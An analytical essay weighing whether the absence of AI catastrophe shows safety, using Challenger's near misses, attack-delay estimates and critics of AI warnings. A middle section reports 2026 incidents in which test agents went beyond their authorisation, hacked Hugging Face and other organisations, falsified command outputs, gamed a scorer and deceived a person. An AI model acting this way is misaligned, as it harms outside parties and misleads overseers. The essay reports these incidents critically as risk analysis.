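Feynman's report also explains why near misses can be better evidence than a clean record. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. All 24 flights before Challenger's last had returned. The chance of that was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the safe landings favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. Feynman pointed out that with a risk as low as the managers claimed, people would see "nothing but a string of perfect flights", whereas a higher risk would also produce near failures. The damaged seals were therefore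 much stronger evidence than the landings, and they supported the engineers' estimate.

Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its definition of failure. American aviation regulators counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no shuttle engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that the cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but he asked how well anyone knew that. An AI developer could make the same change by counting only catastrophes as failures and treating lesser events as things to repair.

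### How near misses change people's choices

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people generally reason as NASA's officials did. They asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed, even though luck had helped prevent a failure in the near miss.

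In further studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choice could have been sensible if they had taken the near miss as evidence that failure was less likely.

Later experiments used scenarios such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People underestimate danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the 2012 paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Dillon adds that people do more to protect themselves when the description of a near miss emphasizes the harm it almost caused. Two people with the same facts about cost and probability can therefore act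 differently because they heard the last near miss described differently. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", a phrase that emphasizes the danger but adds no evidence of it.

Near misses are easy to exaggerate as well as to ignore. Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes an article in which Tinsley, Dillon and their colleague Peter Madsen report that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. However, a study that starts from disasters can't show how often near misses lead to nothing. If an industry had 1,000 near misses for every disaster, near misses would still precede nearly every disaster, but a single near miss would give little reason to expect a disaster next.

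### The incidents of July 2026

All the incidents occurred during tests of how well AI agents can hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated part of it at OpenAI's request but without payment, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Anthropic then searched its own records, and Chan (2026) reported the result in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its incident in early August.

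| Whose test | Scale | Known damage | What ended it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board from 7 to 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took limited private data; they later gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face cut off access on its side; OpenAI stopped the tests after a security alert on 19 July | OpenAI, Greenblatt |
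| Anthropic | Three organisations breached, found in a review of more than 141,000 test runs | Unauthorised access to the three organisations | Nobody intervened at the time; Anthropic found the breaches in its records on 24 July | Anthropic, Chan |
| AISI | 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, from 25 to 28 July | None known | A person whom an agent had targeted rejected its code; network monitoring raised the alarm | AISI |

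OpenAI's agents were trying to find answers to a test called ExploitGym, or ways to satisfy its automatic scorer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. The order of events makes that unlikely for the largest incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. A government institute also had no product to promote.

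### What stopped the agents

OpenAI's incident has the clearest parallel with the O-rings because OpenAI, like NASA, repaired the symptom and carried on. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, tightened access to it and resumed the tests, and the agents were back online by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

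But the cause seems to have been different from the one in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, where participants knew about the near miss and felt safer. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. If so, OpenAI mainly needed a better way to pass warnings between teams. Attitudes may also matter. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a study found that NASA recognised near misses more often when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project.

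Barriers stopped the attack only after agents had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July and spent 13 to 19 July working their way into OpenAI's own systems. The damage was limited in large part because the agents had such limited goals. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. OpenAI found that many agents already had the answer they needed and continued only because they misunderstood how its scorer worked.

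Nobody had designed that limit. Agents seeking money or disruption could have done much more damage with the same access, so luck played a large part in limiting the harm. Luck was not the only factor, because some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. If safety training produced those refusals, it was a real barrier, though it did not stop roughly 700 agents.

Anthropic's breaches were smaller but are better evidence of vulnerability. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found it only by looking back through its records, so no outside defence or live monitoring stopped the model. The models had their usual safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

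AISI's case comes closest to one in which the safeguards worked. Two independent barriers held, and Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes the institute's finding that all the attempts failed. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been active for up to three days. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute called one sequence of actions its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. In that case the protection was one alert volunteer or employee, and someone else in the same position might have accepted the code.

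### Which triggers the incidents bear on

The July break-in is most closely connected to OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Agents broke into a working company without human direction, using flaws that nobody had reported. They did this against real defenders, whereas laboratory tests can overstate what a model would do outside the laboratory. It is therefore hard to argue that the High level marks an ability with no practical consequences.

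The incidents are weaker evidence about the Critical level, which requires success against many well-defended systems. OpenAI's agents broke into only a few organisations' systems, and an organisation that doesn't notice an intruder may not have been well defended.

These incidents also bear on the proposed red line against AI systems acting independently online. OpenAI's agents pursued unauthorised targets for days, and agents were already evading restrictions during training. METR and Redwood found more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they examined, in which agents falsified the record of a command's result. The falsifications they saw were easily spotted trials, and agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nobody can say whether this crossed the red line, because there is no agreed test for it, but the behaviour it concerns has now occurred.

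The incidents have almost no bearing on the biological and chemical thresholds, which have the longest periods without observed harm. A break-in at a company by software agents is not evidence of whether a novice could produce a pathogen.

### How far the incidents undercut "nothing happened"

No catastrophe has occurred since the thresholds were met. But within months of that point, dangerous behaviour of the kind the warnings described appeared publicly in both cybersecurity and autonomy.

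The incidents also show what happened when the ability was present but the main safeguards were missing, which the record of ordinary use does not. OpenAI had not applied its customer safeguards to the tests. It later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the settings and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that customers' agents have not caused similar incidents because the safeguards work, rather than because the model is harmless.

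The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI alone. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess safeguards, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had used this incident to improve the monitor's detection of such behaviour, so the claim is a poor guide to how well the monitor would detect a different incident.

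The tests differed from ordinary use in other ways too. They asked agents to hack, which few customers do, and many of the ExploitGym tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. AISI gave its agents internet access and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An office assistant with its safeguards on should behave this way much less often, though criminals can set up an agent much as the testers did.

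Even a serious incident may be far from a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate four steps: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any means of recovery. They argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. The July incidents are good evidence of initial failures and failed barriers. They also involved some spread, from one set of agents to hundreds and from OpenAI's systems to Hugging Face's. People stopped the activity and recovered, so the incidents provide no evidence for the last step.

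No one knows how many small incidents to expect for each large one. Feynman could make a rough estimate for the space shuttle's engines because engineers had counted both failures and hours of use. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

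For AI agents, even the first half of that calculation, the rate of incidents, is missing. AISI found unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, or about one per 47,000. The figures differ so much partly because AISI's runs all had internet access and Anthropic's total covers tests of many kinds. The incidents so far are also compatible with one in 100 leading to severe harm or one in 100,000. At ten incidents a year, the first rate would mean a disaster about every ten years, and the second about every 10,000 years.

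Investigators could narrow the range by studying how much further the agents would have gone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among METR's questions, along with which safeguards were active and whether a developer's fixes address the cause. Time to find out may be limited. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That is a personal judgement, but it is worth taking seriously because more capable agents might leave fewer traces than the messages, reasoning and clumsy falsifications that let investigators reconstruct the July attack. The number of known near misses could then fall while the danger grew.

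## The delay between a capability and its use for harm

"Too little time has passed" can mean that attacks are rare, so a year or two without one is normal even if AI has already raised the yearly risk. The earlier comparison of the four explanations used this meaning. The phrase can also mean that attacks take time to prepare, so the first ones could not have happened yet, however many people are working on them. In that case, the harm rate has not yet risen, and the danger stays hidden until the first attackers are ready.

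The two meanings give different weight to a quiet period. Let D be the delay in years, and let u be the yearly increase in harm once attackers are ready. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no danger" after T quiet years is

1, if T is shorter than D

exp(u(T − D)), if T is longer than D

A period without harm is therefore not evidence of safety until the delay D has passed. Suppose someone claimed in May 2025 that AI had raised the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.3% to 30%. With no delay, 18 months without a catastrophe favour the view that the risk stayed at 0.3% by 1.7 to 1. With a delay of one year, only six of those months count, and the ratio drops to 1.2 to 1. With a delay of two years, none of them count yet.

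In practice, some attackers would be ready sooner than others. If preparation were equally likely to take any time up to four years, and attackers began projects at a steady pace, 18 months without an attack would provide only as much evidence as a little over three months at the full rate of attacks.

### From a closed model to an open one

The first part of the delay is the time a capability takes to reach people who want to misuse it. Someone who can get past a closed model's safeguards has the capability on the day of release, while others have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

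Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models trailed the most capable models by about four months on average in general ability in May 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking in October. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

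The lag in biology is harder to establish. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. On Epoch AI's general index, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July 2025, two months after Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4, though the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that Qwen3 may not have been ahead. Yet OpenAI's tests the following month implied that no open-weight model had reached its High level in biology. A general index can therefore suggest that open-weight models have a dangerous biology ability before they do. Once an open-weight model has the ability, its refusals will add little delay. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, every open-weight model tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions.

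### Learning, materials, planning and attack

An attacker with a capable model still has to learn to use it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programmes, argues that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve (summarised in George Mason University, 2024). Few novices in the Active Site trial finished the laboratory work within eight weeks, and Righetti expected most successes to come from people who kept going for about a year. Computer crime is much quicker to learn. CBN's *AI Company Reports Attempts to Create Bioweapons and Malicious Cyberattacks* reports Anthropic's view that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

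Getting materials adds almost nothing to the delay for a hacker, who needs only a computer. It adds more for violent attacks, even when the weapon is simple. *Weapon Acquisition and the Pathway to Violence* (2026), from the American research organisation CNA, reports that mass shooters bought their guns an average of 54 days before the attack. Biological materials should take longer to get, especially for people who avoid ordinary suppliers because an order could lead the police to them.

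Planning often takes months. The US National Institute of Justice found that terrorists' preparations generally began less than six months before an attack, with international groups taking longer. The first warning of the Canadian shooting of February 2026 may have come eight months earlier, when, according to a lawsuit by British Columbia, OpenAI identified the shooter's account (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*). AI could shorten planning. In November 2026, federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan mass-casualty and power grid attacks, Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*.

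Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons, carrying out the attack itself, is less well understood than the laboratory work, which most tests of AI models examine.

These parts of the delay can overlap, since an attacker can plan while still learning. Adding them up therefore overstates the delay for someone who starts on the day a company releases a model, but few people would start that soon.

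### How long weapons programmes took before AI

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, whose members gave long interviews for CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Bleek summarises the dates in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult's leader ordered work on a biological toxin after the group was humiliated in Japan's 1990 election. Members released their first product within months, and it harmed nobody. That autumn they dismantled their facilities because they expected a police raid. They began again with a different agent in 1992 and failed again in 1993. In 1995, five years after the first order, the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon.

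The delay before Aum Shinrikyo's first attempt was short, but its biological attacks never succeeded. The police did not notice the early attempts. They collected samples after neighbours complained in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. An observer in early 1994 would have recorded several quiet years, although the group had repeatedly tried to commit mass murder during them. The lack of known attempts since May 2025 could be equally misleading.

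State programmes lasted far longer. South Africa's ran for 12 years and the American one for 27. A programme could have had a weapon long before it closed, so these figures measure how long governments funded the work. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus count about two dozen state programmes since 1900. Most employed fewer than 100 people and never had effective weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that secrecy was one reason for slow progress, because people in a hidden programme can't freely share what they learn.

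All of these cases predate modern AI, and the thresholds assume that AI makes such work easier. If a model gives a novice a great deal of uplift, it should also shorten the years of trial and error. The larger the claimed uplift, the less well Aum's five years explain the absence of harm so far.

### Where the delay has run out

The estimates below combine these cases with guesses about learning to hack, planning a crime and obtaining biological materials, for which there are no good figures.

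| Part of the delay | Fraud and ordinary hacking | Biological attack by a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | None with a closed model; four to seven months for an open-weight one | None with a closed model; unknown for an open-weight one |
| Learning | Days to weeks | Two months to a year or more |
| Materials | Almost none | Weeks to months, longer in secret |
| Planning | Hours to weeks | Up to about six months |
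| Carrying out | Immediate | Unknown |

The delay is over for fraud and ordinary hacking. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. AISI found that by June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks. On a longer simulated attack it only matched a model from November 2025, though AISI regards that comparison as weaker evidence. In October Epoch AI reported that a newer version, GLM-5.3, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Researchers produced these attacks, but an expert quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

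If the High level marks a real rise in the volume of attacks, that rise should be visible by now, so someone who finds no rise in losses can't say it's just too early to see one. Anthropic's published cases can't show whether total losses have grown.

The Critical level is different, because OpenAI declared it met only in September 2026 and restricts access to Astra's full hacking abilities. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models would match Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

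In biology, the delay depends on the attacker. A fast novice might use a closed model from the first day, learn the laboratory work in eight weeks and then prepare for six months, a delay of about eight months. A slow novice might wait seven months for an open-weight model, work in a laboratory for a year and then prepare for six months, a delay of 25 months.

| Trigger | Fast novice ready | Slow novice ready |
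|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, May 2025 | January 2026 | June 2027 |
| High in biology and chemistry, July 2025 | March 2026 | August 2027 |
| CB-1, September 2026 | May 2027 | October 2028 |

The fast case is generous to the attacker, since few novices finished in the trial. Even so, the fastest novices could have attacked in only about ten of the 18 months since ASL-3, and the slow ones in none. The first two triggers were also precautionary. If no model had the ability until Claude Mythos 5.1, the delay began in September 2026 and even the fast novice is still months from being ready.

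### A time limit for "not yet"

The main objection to explaining the absence of harm by a delay is that people can always extend the delay. If harm does not come within two years, they can say that the delay is three, and nothing that happens would count against them. Developers' statements sometimes have this weakness because they set no date after which they would be wrong. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and according to Transformer it described GPT-5.2 in the same words that December.

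A claim that a capability will eventually lead to harm can't be tested if it sets no time limit, because any record is compatible with an unlimited delay. The claim becomes testable if the person making it states in advance the maximum delay, the event from which the delay is measured, and the rate of harm to expect afterwards. Once the maximum delay has passed, each month without harm counts against the claim.

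People who are unsure of the delay can divide their belief among several values. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that a kind of AI misuse is dangerous, and that if it is, it will cause two extra incidents a year after a delay of one, two or five years, each equally likely. After three years without extra incidents, a delay of one or two years is very unlikely. A five-year delay is still consistent with the record, but the person initially gave only a 17% chance that the misuse was dangerous and the delay was that long, so their overall belief in the danger falls from 50% to 28%. They could still argue that the harm is only delayed, but with much less confidence than at the start. After six years without extra incidents, their belief in the danger falls to about 4%.

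Someone who forecasts harm by a certain date may extend that deadline without penalty only for a reason they named beforehand. Compulsory DNA screening could be one, because it might make materials take longer to get. Defenders might also use the delay to fix the weaknesses attackers would have exploited, and then the harm may never occur. Forecasters should therefore state which defences they assume.

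A time limit helps little with the rarest harms. For the epidemics in the experts' forecasts, a two-year delay would lengthen the wait for even modest evidence only from about 91 years to 93. The limit is most useful for events that should happen earlier and more often, such as arrests of people without scientific training who made some progress toward causing harm with a model's help.

### Models that change during the wait

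Developers replace their models much faster than an attacker could prepare a biological weapon. Epoch AI's records show that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and replaced it with Opus 4.1 after 75 days. Anthropic had released three more versions by mid-April 2026, so on average a version was the newest Opus model for less than three months. The Decoder reports an estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, it would grow about ninefold in 18 months.

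No single level of ability is therefore tested for long. If a novice carries out an attack in 2027, they will probably have used several models, most of them far more capable than Claude Opus 4. The attack would not show that Anthropic had set its 2025 threshold correctly, because the decisive help might have come from abilities that no model had in 2025.

However, the wait does not start again with each release, because every later flagship should be at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 and an attacker can move a half-finished project to the newest one. Abilities at or above the ASL-3 level have been available continuously for 18 months, though behind changing safeguards. If several more years pass without harm, well beyond any delay people had specified in advance, that will be stronger evidence against the 2025 threshold than if models had not improved, because attackers will have had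 better tools than the threshold required.

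## The argument that predicted AI catastrophes never arrived

Some critics use the absence of harm to judge the people who gave the warnings. Their argument has four steps:

1. People worried about AI said that certain systems were too dangerous to build or release.
2. Developers built and released those systems.
3. No catastrophe followed.
4. Warnings about today's systems therefore deserve little belief.

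The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. One is that the earlier warnings implied a catastrophe by now, since otherwise its absence would not make them wrong. The other is that today's warnings come from the same people or the same kind of reasoning, so that old errors count against them.

### How the critics make the case

The CSIS commentary *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* makes the argument most bluntly, treating the fear of AI as one more in a long line of mistaken scares. Its examples include a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine and a claim from the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people, though it now has eight billion.

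Mueller (2026), a political scientist, gives a longer list of past alarms in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. It starts after the First World War, when the British prime minister and others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, said that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. Mueller thinks that alarm moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and that AI was the only threat the alarmists had left.

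Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* explains such lists by arguing that the demand for apocalypses is "much greater than the supply". According to the essay, popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation first appeared right after the First World War, not during the Industrial Revolution or when trains and electric light changed daily life. It has returned in new forms ever since, including fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The essay accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. But if a society produces these fears whether or not there is a danger, a new fear is weak evidence of danger.

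The commentator Richard Hanania makes a narrower argument. He thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct, but he separates it from the prediction that AI would transform the world. In his view, the accuracy of the first prediction makes the lack of economic growth, job losses and upheaval more puzzling. His argument is harder to answer because slow technical progress can't explain the missing effects.

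A forecast can match a trend for decades and still be wrong about where it leads. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the curve did well for three decades. It implied 5.0 billion people in 1990, and the world had passed five billion by 1987. But it implied 26.6 billion in 2020, whereas the United Nations estimate for 2026 is about 8.3 billion, because families had chosen to have fewer children. An observer in 1990 could have cited thirty years of accurate forecasts as evidence for a doomsday that was never going to happen. But the curve gave a figure for every year, so people could see it failing before 2026.

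The writer Casey Mock, in a March 2026 essay quoted at length in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), argues that people who warned of AI catastrophe made predictions that were wrong "nearly without exception", because the path they imagined "keeps failing to materialize". He adds that by calling AI the hinge of history, they gave the American defence department a reason to want control of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise argues, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, that the warnings gave AI companies free publicity. He fears that nobody will listen when true artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area, does arrive.

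A true warning can also attract people who want a powerful weapon, so the harm that warnings do doesn't show that they are false. "Nearly without exception" is a claim about a proportion, which nobody can check without a list of the predictions and what each one said.

### What the warners actually claimed

OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-2 is the usual first example. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious use, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. The harms it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It did not mention mass casualties or give a date or a probability, and it wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Gradient's *OpenAI* summed up the media coverage with the phrase people remember,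 "too dangerous to release".

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model nine months after the first announcement. By then, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers working with OpenAI had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and the company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The finding was also limited because the largest version available to the public until then had half as many parameters as the full model and had been out for only about three months. But more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had reproduced GPT-2, so withholding it would not have kept the ability from anyone determined.

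Critics were right to complain about how OpenAI presented the risk. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, objected at the time that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. There is also continuity between then and now, because Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic. But the harms that OpenAI named did arrive, with later models. The Russian operation whose accounts it banned in October 2026 was producing propaganda of the kind it had described seven years earlier. The GPT-2 decision looks like a warning that came early and was tied too closely to one weak model. Nobody at OpenAI had predicted a catastrophe, so the decision was not a failed prediction of one.

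The second usual example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They put the dangers as questions, including whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". They didn't say that any of these would happen by a certain time. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many expected, and added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

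MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) recorded that no pause had taken place. Developers went on to train many stronger systems, so the letter's condition was met and no catastrophe followed. How much this counts against the signatories depends on how much danger their urgency implied. If it implied a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of no catastrophe in the three years and eight months from the letter to December 2026 would be about 68%, so its absence favours "no danger" by only about 1.5 to 1. Even this ratio overstates the evidence against the signatories, because the stronger systems did not all exist from the first day.

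More recent warnings are closer to being testable. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left a leading AI company, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay. Mueller quotes a common forecast that gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years.

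| Warning | System | Harm | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | None | None |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Any more powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control | None | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI in general | Death of everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Forecast quoted by Mueller, 2026 | AI in general | Human extinction | Within ten years | 10% |

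The two warnings that named a system gave no date, and the two dated warnings set dates that are still in the future. The critics' argument therefore fails for its best-known examples, because none of them predicted that a catastrophe would have happened by now. But the warnings were also too vague to earn their authors any credit.

Some people who warned about AI did make stronger claims. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan recalls people fearing that even a small improvement could let AI improve itself ever faster until it was out of control. Anyone who believed that should have changed their mind, because models have improved a great deal without this happening.

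The critics have also made failed predictions. Hanania notes a long series of claims that AI would never do something that it then did. In an essay drafted in the summer of 2025 and later published in part, Marcus was "hard-pressed to find any domain" where language models truly act without human intervention. A year later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that no person had ordered. Marcus's main claim was that AGI would not arrive within two or three years, and that period has not ended. Still, anyone who discounts people who warn about AI because of their errors should apply the same rule to people who said that the abilities in those warnings would not appear.

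### Replies to the argument

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander criticises this style of reasoning, using the example of a claim that worries about AI are wrong because people once worried about coffee and were wrong. He points out that people also worried too little about tobacco, lead in petrol and OxyContin, which all did great harm. Anyone who relies on past false alarms would have to show that they are more common than dangers people ignored. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this and wonders whether anyone could.

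Alexander also explains why a single example is such weak evidence. Everyone already knows that at least one fear has proved groundless, so a listener learns nothing new from an example that someone went looking for. An example drawn at random from all past fears would be some evidence, though not much. He concedes that a story he had enjoyed from his own side is weak for the same reason. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one, but one mistaken denial does not show that superintelligent AI is possible.

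His reply is strong against the coffee argument but weaker against Mueller and Palladium, because they describe a whole class of similar forecasts. His counterexamples, tobacco and lead, show that serious harm can come with too little warning, but not that people who predict the end of civilisation are usually right. To show that, he would need cases where people forecast a danger and it then arrived. One such case is the fear of another world war after 1918, although Palladium and Mueller both count that forecast as a failure because civilisation survived. Palladium does credit some forecasters of that time with foreseeing the bombing of cities.

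Another reply is that present systems do not test warnings about future ones. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, repeated the institute's warnings a year after the letter and stressed that developers do not know what risks the next generation of AI will bring. Pielke describes a town that was wrongly reassured by having survived an earlier flood. In 1997 forecasters predicted that the Red River would reach 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. This reassured people there because the town had come through 48.8 feet in 1979. The river reached 54 feet and caused $2 billion in damage. Surviving the 1979 flood had not shown that the town could withstand a river five feet higher.

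People who warn of AI catastrophe can always reply that the danger will come with the next model, however many arrive safely. This reply is honest only if they say in advance which level of ability would be dangerous, as developers now do with capability thresholds. Anyone who predicted disaster from a model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity can no longer use this reply, because OpenAI declared on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level. They can still argue that the harm needs more time to appear, or that safeguards are preventing it.

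Versions of two earlier replies can also be made here. The first is that a warning may have prevented the harm it described, which is the preparedness paradox again and needs the same independent evidence. Mueller lends this reply some support, because he quotes with approval a newspaper editorial's view that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint kept the peace, the people who argued for it deserve part of the credit. The second is that a catastrophe that killed everyone could never appear in a list of past forecasts. This reply covers only extinction, since famines and nuclear wars leave survivors to record them.

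### Whether a 10% forecast can be wrong

Mueller's most original complaint is about how current warnings are phrased. Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent a nuclear war, so his credibility suffered as the years passed without one. Mueller calls people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade "more cagey", because they can claim to have been "90 percent right" if everyone is still alive in ten years.

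He is correct that a quiet decade cannot refute a single forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe, since that forecast gave a quiet decade a 90% chance. But "90 percent right" misdescribes the result. The 10% forecast did slightly worse than a 1% forecast would have, by a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1, and would have done much better had the event occurred. A miss counts more heavily against a confident forecast. Seismologists once gave a 95% probability to an earthquake at Parkfield, California, within a stated period, and none came. If their figure had been right, that would have happened only one time in 20.

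A collection of 10% forecasts can be wrong in the same way as one confident forecast. If the forecasts concern separate events and each event really has a 10% chance, then

chance that none of n events happens = 0.9 multiplied by itself n times

| Number of 10% forecasts, none of which came true | Chance of this if 10% was right | Likelihood ratio in favour of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 |
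| 10 | 35% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 6.7 |
| 29 | 4.7% | 16 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 117 |

If 29 forecasts in a row, each given a 10% chance, fail to come true, the usual 95% standard would reject 10% as the right figure. The test can also show that 10% was too low. Out of 100 such forecasts, about ten should come true, and a well-calibrated forecaster would see fewer than five or more than 16 less than 5% of the time.

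The same arithmetic applies to the critics' own list. Mueller and Palladium between them name about eight separate dangers: gas warfare, nuclear war, Japan, China, terrorism, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. If each had had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, there would still have been a 43% chance that none did. At the 95% confidence level, the record rules out only chances above about 31% each, and it is too early to count China or global warming as failed predictions. The record is therefore very weak evidence against people who say 10%, but strong evidence against anyone who, like Morgenthau, was nearly certain. If each danger had had a 90% chance, the chance that none destroyed civilisation would have been one in 100 million.

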